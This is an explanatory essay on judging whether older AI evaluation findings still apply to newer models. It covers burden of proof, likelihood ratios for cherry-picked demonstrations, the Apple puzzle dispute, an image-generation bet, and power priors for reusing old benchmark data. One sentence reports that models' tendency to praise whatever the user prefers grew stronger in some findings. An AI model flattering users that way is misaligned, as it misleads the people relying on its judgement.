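If a developer responds to a study by saying its new version is better, it is making a claim about a current system and so owes evidence. To answer that particular study, the evidence must meet three conditions.

| What to supply | Why it matters | In the case of the Oxford trial |
|---|---|---|
| The same measure | A model can improve on one measure and not on another | How often people using the new model name a relevant condition and choose the right action |
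| The method | A change in prompts, tools or scoring can look like a better model | The exact versions compared, the instructions to participants and the scoring rules |
| The data | Outsiders can then look for errors and for groups that did worse | Results for each person and scenario, with identifying details removed |

OpenAI's reply to the Oxford trial, as The New York Times reported it, had none of the three. Its reply to the study that Kucharski discusses was much better, because the team worked from data the researchers had released.

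A single average score is not enough evidence. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that aggregate scores and a lack of access to detailed results limit what anyone can understand about a system. A new medical chatbot might score higher on average because it handles colds well, while getting worse at recognising strokes.

The developer also has to show that the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the old version gets 70 of 100 cases right and the new version gets 76 of another 100. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −6 to +18 percentage points, so the new version could be slightly worse. Academic researchers often omit this step too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that only 16% of the studies in a review of AI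 benchmarks used statistical methods when comparing models.

### How the burden moves during an exchange

These points lead to a rule of thumb:

1. Whoever makes a claim about a current system gives evidence first. An old study is a start, and it is worth more if its cause probably still applies.
2. Pointing out that the model has changed is a good reason to add a date to the claim. It doesn't show that the result has changed.
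3. Anyone who goes on to say that the new model is better, or just as bad, has made a new claim and must support it.
4. A result with the same measure, the method and the data passes the burden back. The other side must then name a specific flaw or produce a better result.
5. If nobody can go further, whoever has to decide takes the safer course, and whoever can test most easily runs the next test.

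Suppose Daniel wants to sell Priya a chatbot for the clinic website she runs, and she objects that it tells people with emergencies to stay at home. Her objection is a claim about the current product, so she has to support it. She cites a 2024 study in which the chatbot gave this advice in 30 of 100 emergency cases.

"That was two versions ago," Daniel replies. He is right, and Priya should say that the 2024 version did this and that she doesn't know about the current one. If Daniel stopped there, he would have shown only that neither of them knows whether the current version still does it. But he adds, "We've fixed it," and he owes evidence for that claim.

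He offers an internal report that users are 40% more satisfied. Priya can reject this without doing any research, because the study measured how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice, not how satisfied users were. A week later he returns with the study's 100 cases, the new version's full answers and the scoring rules. The chatbot now gives the dangerous advice in 8 of the 100 cases.

Priya now owes a reply, and "I still don't trust it" would not be enough. She points out that the 100 cases have been online since 2024, so the new model may have learned the answers in training. That flaw is specific and cheap to test for. The clinic's doctors write 50 new cases and keep them secret, and Daniel's company pays an independent group to test the model on them.

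Priya leaves the chatbot off the website until the results arrive. She can make that choice without proving that the chatbot is dangerous, but she would have to prove it if she told a newspaper that it was.

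## Weighing a new model offered as a counterexample

People who think an old finding is out of date usually offer one success rather than a full re-test, such as a screenshot of a new model doing a task that models failed in the study. If the study claimed that no model can do the task, a single genuine success refutes it. But most findings are about how often models fail, and how much one success counts against such a finding depends on how the person got it.

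### What one success is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation under one explanation ÷ chance of it under the other

Suppose an old study found that models nearly always fail at a task. A new model would succeed in 5% of attempts if the finding still holds, and in 60% if it no longer does. Someone announces a single attempt in advance, and the model succeeds. This success is evidence that the finding no longer holds, because it is 12 times as likely (60 ÷ 5) in that case as it would be if the finding still held.

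The probability also depends on the odds before the attempt, which the ratio multiplies. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds rise from 1:1 to 12:1, or a 92% chance that the finding no longer holds. Even odds are a reasonable starting point. Queen and Zou classed 22 findings as expired and 28 as not, and with those starting odds the same success gives about 90%.

Now suppose the person tried 20 times and posted only the best result, with a screenshot that doesn't show the number of tries. If the finding no longer holds, at least one success is practically certain. If it does hold, the chance is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The ratio falls to 1.56 to 1, which raises the probability that the finding no longer holds from 50% to only 61%.

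If the person had published all 20 attempts and only one had succeeded, the evidence would support the old finding instead. One success in 20 is what we would expect from a 5% success rate. If the attempts are independent, that count favours the old finding by more than a million to one.

An announced failure has a 95% chance of occurring if the old finding still holds and a 40% chance if it doesn't, so it favours the finding by 2.4 to 1. It takes about three such failures to cancel one announced success. People are partly right to pay more attention to a new success than to a new failure, because a success would be surprising if nothing had changed, while even an improved model often fails.

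This reasoning reverses when the old study reported high reliability. Suppose the study found that a chatbot sent people with emergencies to hospital in 95% of cases, and the worry is that an update has cut this to 40%. A failure would then be the surprising result if the old rate still held.

| What someone reports | Old study found 5% success | Old study found 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| One announced success | 12 to 1 for "overturned" | 2.4 to 1 for the old finding |
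| One announced failure | 2.4 to 1 for the old finding | 12 to 1 for "overturned" |
| A success picked from 20 attempts | 1.56 to 1 for "overturned" | Almost no evidence |
| A failure picked from 20 attempts | Almost no evidence | 1.56 to 1 for "overturned" |

### How a demonstration can mislead

Selective reporting, whether or not anyone intends it, makes readers likely to see a success even if the old finding still holds. If a thousand people each try the task once and the model succeeds 5% of the time, about fifty will have something impressive to post, and the rest will have less reason to post.

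A leaked or famous test item has the same effect. If a model without the general skill has a 50% chance of getting a question right because its training data contained the answer, the ratio in the example drops from 12 to 1.2. The developer Simon Willison (2026) informally tests models by asking for a pelican riding a bicycle. In April 2026 he shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle. The image is evidence that the model can produce such a scene, but by itself it doesn't show how many attempts that took or how the model handles subjects that people haven't already been using as tests for years.

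People can credit a new model with a success that came from a new test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without stating the rules or the goal. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%, but only with a special test set-up. This result refutes any claim that no AI system can do well on the test. However, the jump from 0.43% to 100% doesn't measure how much the model improved, because the set-up changed too.

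Users can also supply part of the answer. A person who knows the solution may reply "check the second step again" until the model gets it right, then post the final answer. Every correction gives the model another attempt and reveals where the mistake was. The simplest safeguard is to have someone who does not know the answer run the test, or to decide on the messages beforehand.

Sometimes the new model's success is real but isn't on what the older study measured, as when a company answers a field result with a benchmark score. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter accepts that GPT-5.4 might help the public with medical questions much better than the models in the Oxford trial did, but says nobody can assume this without experiments. Exam scores did not predict people's results in that trial, so a higher exam score is about as likely whether or not the problem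 with real users has gone away, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Personal impressions are even weaker evidence when the other side has a measurement. Someone who says "I use it every day and it never does that" usually hasn't counted the attempts or checked the answers. People can be wrong even about their own work. Software developers, for example, have misjudged how AI tools affected their speed.

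### The Apple puzzle dispute

In June 2025, a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), set off an argument in which nearly all of these problems came up. The paper tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, so eight disks need at least 255 moves and ten need at least 1,023.

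The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini handled small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of failure, the models also began to reason less, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models do not develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

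Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. None of his three main objections depended on a newer model.

He was right about the River Crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers had scored the models as failing it. They dropped those sizes from their revised paper, describing them as less suitable for testing planning. They added that the models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

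His objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so the full list for 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens and exceed the output limit, but the list for eight disks needs only about 2,550. He acknowledged that the models failed well before the limit and suggested that they were cutting their answers short, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move, and in the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first illegal or mistaken move typically came at around move 40.

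For his third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of the moves. He reports very high accuracy, though he says he could not afford enough trials for a firm result. Writing the program shows that a model knows the procedure, but doesn't test whether it can carry out the moves without a slip, as listing them does. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand although software could do it. The program is enough for someone who just needs the puzzle solved, but the slips are a concern for someone who wants a model to work through a long checklist that no program can handle.

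Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, rejected Lawsen's reply in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, saying that the reply's claims about complexity did not explain the data. He had a good case on the failures at eight disks, but the impossible puzzles in the Apple paper were a real mistake.

### What later tests of the puzzles found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the argument about output length directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from where it had left off, and ran ten trials for each number of disks. The model still began to have problems at around eight disks. When two copies of the model split the work, problems began at four disks, often because the two copies went back and forth in a loop.

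On solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little difficulty with the smallest puzzles, including the size that Apple's defence relied on. The hardest were those with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the failure with three pairs did not carry over even to another model from the same year, although the failure on the Tower of Hanoi did.

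A later explanation of the Tower of Hanoi failures needs no sudden breakdown in reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up with the length of the task, until one is large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, r for the rate at which noise builds up and q for the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

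accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × length²))

If a model solves half of all eight-disk puzzles, this version of the formula predicts that it will solve about 94% with seven disks, 16% with nine and 4% with ten. The drop looks like a collapse only because each added disk doubles the solution's length. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, but deviated in some and failed completely in one.

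By April 2026, newer models could handle harder problems than older ones, but they still failed once problems became hard enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models on nine tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty on most tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro did nearly as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple originally tested, typically broke down between the first and third levels on tasks with many steps or constraints.

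*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes the most impressive result. A system built around a language model solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a million moves. This shows that engineers can use models that make mistakes to build systems that complete long procedures without error. It is not a counterexample to the claim about a model working alone, because the model had the rest of the system to support it.

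| Test | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List every move (Shojaee and colleagues) | Can the model carry out a long procedure alone? | Accuracy fell from seven or eight disks |
| Write a program (Lawsen) | Does the model know the procedure? | High accuracy at 15 disks, in few trials |
| List a few moves at a time (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) | Was the length of each answer the problem? | Still failed at around eight disks |
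| Use a system built around the model (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*) | Can a larger system complete the procedure? | No errors at 20 disks |

The broad conclusions people drew from the puzzles have held up much less well than the measurements. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Marcus argued that nobody would solve physics with systems that could not manage eight disks. Less than a year later, in May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). That success is strong evidence against treating errors in a long list of moves as a sign that a model can't do serious mathematics, though it does not show that the model could list the 255 moves for eight disks without an error.

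*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* places Apple's paper in a sixty-year line of arguments about what neural networks can't do. In a similar case in the late 1960s, Minsky and Papert showed that a single-layer network cannot represent "one or the other, but not both". Their result still holds for single-layer networks, though networks with more layers can represent this relation.

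### Agreeing on the test in advance

Much of the Apple dispute was about the rules, and it came after everyone had seen the results. If both sides agree on the rules beforehand, neither can pick the attempt that best suits its case or change what counts as a success. The blogger Scott Alexander tried this in June 2022, when image generators were bad at combining details. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected the problem to go away soon. A reader called Vitor thought it showed a lack of real understanding, and the two bet $100.

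In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would produce ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using images from Google's Imagen that he scored at three out of five. His readers objected, and professional graders at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, gave the same images one out of five. One flaw was that the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe. Alexander withdrew his claim. Without outside graders, people might have kept citing his post as proof that the old criticism no longer applied.

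Other people's impressions were no more reliable. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance of a win in 2023, but DALL-E 3 got only two out of five when Surge AI's graders tested it in January 2024. Later in 2024, the post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave images from the same model three. On the bet's final day, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

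The terms of the bet were generous to him. A model that draws any given prompt correctly only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries, and so a 32% chance of getting at least three of the five prompts right and winning. GPT-4o did far better than the bet required. It got all five right on the first try, which such a weak model would do about three times in ten million, so luck does not explain the result.

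In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but objects to the conclusion he drew from it. Alexander had described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. Five prompts are a small sample of that ability, and they had been public for three years, long enough for developers to train on them. Marcus then asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row.

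However, a leak probably does not explain the whole improvement. Marcus reports that GPT-4o also got a new prompt right, for a scientist at a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee, and he calls the model markedly better than DALL-E 2. Alexander reports that it failed on a longer prompt he had made up. These results are compatible, because by mid-2025 the model could usually combine a few details but still lost track when there were many. The 2022 failures were gone, but "master" was too strong a word.

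An agreed test could keep the advantages of the bet and avoid most of these objections if both sides settled the following points before anyone ran it:

- the claim, in words that both sides accept
- new test items, which someone outside the dispute writes and keeps secret
- the exact model, settings and tools, and what the user may say
- the number of attempts, with every result published
- the pass mark, and a judge who does not know which model produced which answer

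Such a test can be small when the two predictions are far apart. With the rates used earlier, 5% and 60%, ten new items would be enough if the model tries each one once and passes with at least three correct answers. A model that still had the old fault would pass about 1% of the time, and an improved one would fail about 1% of the time. If the two sides expect 50% and 60%, they will need hundreds of items.

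### When a critic offers one new failure

Critics also choose which examples to report. Marcus says that he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. His examples are good evidence that GPT-4o had not mastered the skill. They would be very weak evidence that nothing had changed since 2022, because an hour's search would also find failures in a model that succeeded 60% or even 95% of the time. His prediction has the same weakness. It would be a fair test if he specified which kinds of prompt to use and what share of failures would count as "easy to find".

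In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google collected examples of AI failures that people had shared on social media, identified the simple skills involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They gave 544 prompts, in groups of four close variants, to 18 models. The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every close variant, their average fell to 85.8%.

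If a model is 97% accurate, someone who asks it a hundred such questions has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Genuine screenshots of mistakes are therefore to be expected even from a model that has improved enormously. Kelly and colleagues' figures probably overstate how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong.

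The same failure matters much more to someone who has relied on an old claim of reliability. If a company once reported that its model reads simple charts correctly 99.9% of the time, and an updated version fails a customer's first announced test, the customer has good reason to stop and run more tests. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' study involved visual perception, and more reasoning time helped the models much less with visual perception than with text.

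Evidence of AI's failures can also go out of date. In 2025, Marcus cited poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, to support his case. Faisal reports that in the 2026 results, four teams scored above 85% and the best reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The teams built their systems for the competition, so the scores do not show how a standard chatbot would do. But anyone who still cites the 2025 results as a limit of AI has the same duty to update their view as the people who cited GPT-4o's successes.

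## Calculating how much an old result still counts

A small test of a new model often gives a different result from a large study of the old one. Ignoring the old study wastes information if the two systems are alike, but pooling the results as if nothing had changed lets the older, larger sample dominate the combined estimate. Statisticians face the same problem when they plan a clinical trial and already have results from earlier ones. One of their methods, the power prior, lets them give the old data any weight from none to full.

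### The power prior

Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed the method for cases such as a new cancer trial whose treatment differs only slightly from an earlier one. It is a Bayesian method, so it starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and updates them with new data. The prior comes from the old study:

π(θ | D₀, a) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a × π₀(θ)

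- θ is the unknown quantity, such as the share of tasks a new agent would solve in the long run.
- D₀ is the old data.
- L(θ | D₀) is the likelihood, the probability of getting the old data if the true value were θ.
- a is the weight of the old data, from 0 to 1.
- π₀(θ) is the initial prior, or how probable each value of θ seemed before the old study.
- π(θ | D₀, a) is the resulting prior for the new test.
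- ∝ means "is proportional to". The probabilities still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

The old data count fully when a = 1 and not at all when a = 0, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. After the new test, the researcher multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the new data, which always count fully.

### A worked example

Suppose an old agent solved 30 of 100 tasks. A researcher picks 20 of those tasks at random, and the new agent solves 12. Apart from a constant that cancels out, the likelihood of the old result is θ^30 × (1 − θ)^70. Raising it to the power a gives θ^(30a) × (1 − θ)^(70a), so the weight a multiplies the old counts. At a = 0.2, the 30 successes and 70 failures become 6 and 14, and the old study counts as 20 tasks. In general, an old study of n tasks counts as a × n tasks.

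The researcher uses a flat initial prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data, so the estimate is

estimated success rate = (1 + 12 + 30a) ÷ (2 + 20 + 100a)

| a | Old study is worth | Arithmetic | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 13 ÷ 22 | 59% | 38–78% |
| 0.2 | 20 tasks | (13 + 6) ÷ (22 + 20) = 19 ÷ 42 | 45% | 31–60% |
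| 1 | 100 tasks | (13 + 30) ÷ (22 + 100) = 43 ÷ 122 | 35% | 27–44% |

The last row, which gives the old data full weight, has the narrowest interval but is probably the worst estimate, because it mostly reflects the old agent's performance. An agent with a true rate of 30% would solve 12 or more of 20 tasks only about once in 200 tries, so the rate has very probably changed.

The researcher should also look up how the old agent did on the same 20 tasks. It would have solved about six in a typical sample of 20. If it solved nine of these, the sample was easier than average, and the new agent's score of 12 out of 20 makes it look better than it is.

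### Similarity and type of claim

According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of the power prior is that the exponent *a* is hard to choose. It is easier to choose by deciding how many new tasks the old study is worth. Someone who would trade an old study of 100 tasks for 20 new ones would set *a* at 0.2.

The more alike the two systems are, the higher a can be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) that earlier generations of a device can sometimes predict how a new one will perform if the changes are minor, because a device typically acts on one part of the body. That reason does not apply to a newly trained model, since training can change its behaviour on any task. A small change to the harness around the same snapshot is closer to the FDA's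 case, although even that can matter a great deal for an agent.

The FDA also recommends that the old and new studies have similar endpoints, patients and dates, and that companies include unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, similarly says that before joining two AI evaluation results, researchers should check that they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or supply separate evidence to cover the difference. If the old study counted a task as solved when the agent said it had finished, and the new one checks the files, lowering *a* doesn't fix the mismatch.

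The calculation suits claims about rates and averages, but not existence claims, because one genuine success settles those. Reynolds argues that no single number can express how well a result carries over to every claim, so one paper may need several weights. For example, if an update changed only the agent's web browser, the old results on tasks that don't need a browser could keep a high weight, while results on tasks that do could get almost none. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review a more automatic version for clinical trials, which sorts the old patients into groups and borrows data only from the group that resembles the new patients.

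### Agreement between the old and new results

Another approach is to set the weight a by how well the two results agree. Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, base the weight on the probability that the old and new rates differ by less than a chosen margin. In the example, there is only about a 5% chance that the two agents' rates are within ten percentage points of each other, so a is set at 0.05, which gives an estimate of 54%.

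Some statisticians instead treat a as another unknown and estimate it from the data. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen (2023) proves that, for a broad class of models, the estimate of a falls to zero as the data grow if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't settle at one if they agree completely. Twenty new tasks also provide little data for estimating a.

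Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, calculates the best weight from the size of the old study and how far the rate has moved. "Best" here means that the resulting predictions do best on average under a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. For a single success rate, the formula is

a = 1 ÷ (2nD + 1)

where n is the number of old tasks and D measures the difference between the old rate p₀ and the new rate p:

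D = p₀ × ln(p₀ ÷ p) + (1 − p₀) × ln((1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p))

If the rates are equal, D is 0 and a is 1. The table applies the formula to an old rate of 30%.

| New agent's true rate | Best a for 100 old tasks | 100 old tasks are worth | 10,000 old tasks would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 35% | 0.47 | 47 | 88 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 19 | 23 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |

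Setting a = 0.2 is reasonable if you think the update raised the success rate by about ten percentage points. If the rate doubled, the old study counts for about as much as three new tasks, however large it was. A benchmark result with thousands of questions may therefore deserve little more weight in the new estimate than a small one.

These figures are rough for a test this small, because the formula assumes the new sample is much larger than the borrowed one. The formula also requires the new rate, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. It is more useful when researchers are trying out scenarios or can use a typical change from earlier updates of the same product. The weight doesn't need to be precise, since Reznik shows that doubling the best weight makes the predictions only slightly worse.

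### Reporting a range

Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying several weights, some small and some large, rather than relying on one. In their example, they analysed an AIDS drug trial with 183 patients and borrowed data from an earlier trial with 823. When the earlier trial had very little weight (an average a of 0.02), the 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from a clear benefit to a clear harm. The interval ruled out zero effect only at the highest weight they tried, an average a of 0.53. Someone who saw only that last analysis wouldn't know how much the conclusion depended on the earlier trial.

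A COVID-19 trial with few patients, *RAndomized Clinical Trial Of NAfamostat Mesylate*, used three weights for the old data: full, half and zero. An AI evaluation could do the same and also report the weight at which the decision changes. Suppose a company will adopt the new agent only if it solves at least half its tasks. In the worked example, the estimate is 50% at a = 0.1, which counts the old study as ten fresh tasks. People who disagree about a then only have to decide whether the old study should count for more or less than that.

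### Why there is no monthly decay rate

AI systems don't change at a steady pace, so old results don't lose a fixed share of their value each month. Suppose a result's weight started at 1 and halved every six months. A two-year-old test of a snapshot that a company still runs unchanged would have a weight of 0.06, although it describes the system in use. A month-old test of a product whose developer replaced the model yesterday would have a weight of 0.89.

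Findings also go out of date at very different speeds, from weeks to years in Queen and Zou's study, so an average rate would be badly wrong for many of them. A finding's age is a reason to check what has changed, and its weight should depend on the result of that check.

The value of *a* also shouldn't fall as new results come in. Reznik proves that if the new system stays the same, further lowering *a* has no benefit, because each new task already dilutes the old ones. If the new system keeps changing, discounting its own earlier results can make sense, but the discount rate would have to be based on how fast it changes.

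### Treating the old score as a lower bound

A simpler approach is to assume the new agent is at least as good as the old one, so a score of 30% becomes a minimum. This is often reasonable for overall ability, since developers have little reason to release a worse model. It is also a sensible precaution. If a security team knows an old agent could break into its network, it should assume the new one can too until a test shows otherwise.

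The assumption fails when an update makes some behaviour worse. GPT-4's score on the prime-number task fell sharply between March and June 2023, even though critics saw no evidence that it had lost any ability. An old error rate isn't a safe maximum, because three of Queen and Zou's 50 findings, including models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers, had grown stronger. A minimum for the average score also doesn't apply to each task. An agent that now solves 60% of tasks may fail some that its predecessor solved, which matters to a customer who depends on those tasks.

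Even where the assumption holds, the minimum should be set below the measured rate to allow for chance. An agent that solved 30 of 100 tasks could have a true success rate as low as about 22%. A range of 22% to 100% for the new agent is rarely narrow enough to decide anything.

### Extending a trend across models

If several earlier versions took the same test, a researcher can draw a line through their scores and extend it to predict the new version's score, but two scores aren't enough. Suppose the last two versions solved 30% and 45%, each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. A straight line predicts 60% for the next version, but chance variation in the two scores alone gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 81%. Testing the new version on 20 tasks would give an interval of about the same width, without assuming that progress follows a line.

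A third and fourth point would show whether the scores follow a line. All the points must come from tests with the same tasks, scoring, harness and budget. A straight line also fails near the maximum score, and in this example it passes 100% four releases after the last one. Fitting the line to the log odds of success avoids impossible scores, but it can't predict a release that departs from the trend. A broad capability index offers more data points, but it doesn't measure the particular task. Trends are least useful for refusals and other product rules, which a developer can reverse quickly.

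Hierarchical models are a common alternative in medicine. They estimate how much results vary between studies and give the old results less weight when the new one differs from them. The FDA explains that these models treat the studies as exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could predict beforehand which study would have the higher rate. That assumption is poor for successive AI models if each usually does better than the last.

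### Borrowing in AI evaluations so far

Drug regulators are taking up these methods. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers borrowing from earlier trials. In AI evaluation, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, used an older version's results as the prior for a newer one, but only on simulated models. They gave each of eight models a fixed chance of success on each of 30 questions, changed those chances at random to imitate updates, and tried to rank the updated models.

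A little old data improved the ranking when there were few new results. With as many as 16 old attempts per question, the old data helped at first but hurt as new results accumulated, because it outweighed them. The simulation may also overstate how well old data works after real updates. Its random changes were as likely to lower a model's chances as to raise them, whereas real updates usually aim to improve scores, so old data would tend to pull every estimate down. Hariri and colleagues don't offer practical advice on how much old data to use, which they leave for future work.

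Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, offer a safer way to use old results. They use earlier models' answers to predict how the new model will do on each question, then ask it the questions that should be most informative. To estimate its score, they take the average prediction for the whole benchmark and correct it using the prediction errors on the questions they asked. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the old models are a poor guide, though bad predictions make it less precise.

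On two collections of benchmarks, this method gave intervals as narrow as those from random sampling with up to five times as many questions. However, it needs question-by-question results from many earlier models, and its intervals are reliable only for fairly large samples, so it would not help a researcher with one old agent and 20 tasks.

### When to run a new test instead

At a = 0.2, the old study in the example saves the researcher 20 runs. If each run costs a dollar, running those tasks will cost less than the time spent discussing the right value of a. The choice of a also matters less with more data. After 20 tasks, raising a from 0 to 0.2 lowers the estimate from 59% to 45%. If the researcher ran the other 80 tasks and the agent kept solving 60%, the same change would lower the estimate from 60% to 55%.

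The calculation is worth doing when each new result is expensive, as in studies with patients, expert graders or agent runs that last for days. Wu and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 for running one model through HELM, a large set of benchmarks. Even then, choosing the questions well may save more than reusing old scores. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also reports that choosing each prompt based on the results so far takes fewer samples than testing all prompts equally.

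Borrowing can't fully replace the new test. With no new tasks, the formula gives roughly the old score whatever the weight (32% at a = 0.2 and 30% at a = 1). The FDA recommends that companies always collect a minimum amount of new data, partly to check whether the borrowed information was appropriate.

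## Running an agent evaluation again on a newer model

An agent may take hundreds of steps through files and web pages during an evaluation, so its score depends on the harness, the budget and the state of the websites as well as on the model. A re-test that changes several of these at once can give an accurate new score but leave it unclear why the score changed.

Suppose a 2025 study reported that an agent completed 30% of a set of bookkeeping tasks and concluded that agents can't do this work. The developer has since released a new model and harness, and an accounting firm wants to know whether the conclusion still holds.

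### Reproducing the old result

The firm should first run the old model in the old harness on the old tasks. A score near 30% suggests that its copy of the test works like the original. A score of 15% would mean that something is different, perhaps a missing setting or a changed website, and the firm should find the cause before it tests the new model.

In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026) repeated an earlier study on its original model before trying others, although their models answered prompts rather than acting as agents. The earlier study had found that GPT-4 catches most security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, but also raises many false alarms. They used the same prompts and the same 142 contracts, ran everything five times, and found the same pattern with GPT-4. Gemma-3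 behaved much like GPT-4, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 raised fewer false alarms and missed many more flaws. Because the reproduction had worked, a mistake in copying the study was unlikely to explain these differences. The researchers could not say which feature of the models was responsible, since the models differed in size and training data as well as design.

The old and new models should run over the same days, because the services that supply them change too. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found several such changes. Some companies replaced a model's weights without notice and kept the name. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers, could by default supply versions of a model with weights stored at different precision. When OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for o3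 and o4-mini, several harnesses broke. An agent that crashes for that reason scores zero, just as it would if it couldn't do the task.

### Freezing the tasks and the scoring

Before seeing any result from the new model, the firm should save fixed copies of the tasks, the input files, any web pages the agent needs and the scoring program. If the firm repairs a task after the new model fails it, the new model gets an advantage the old one didn't have.

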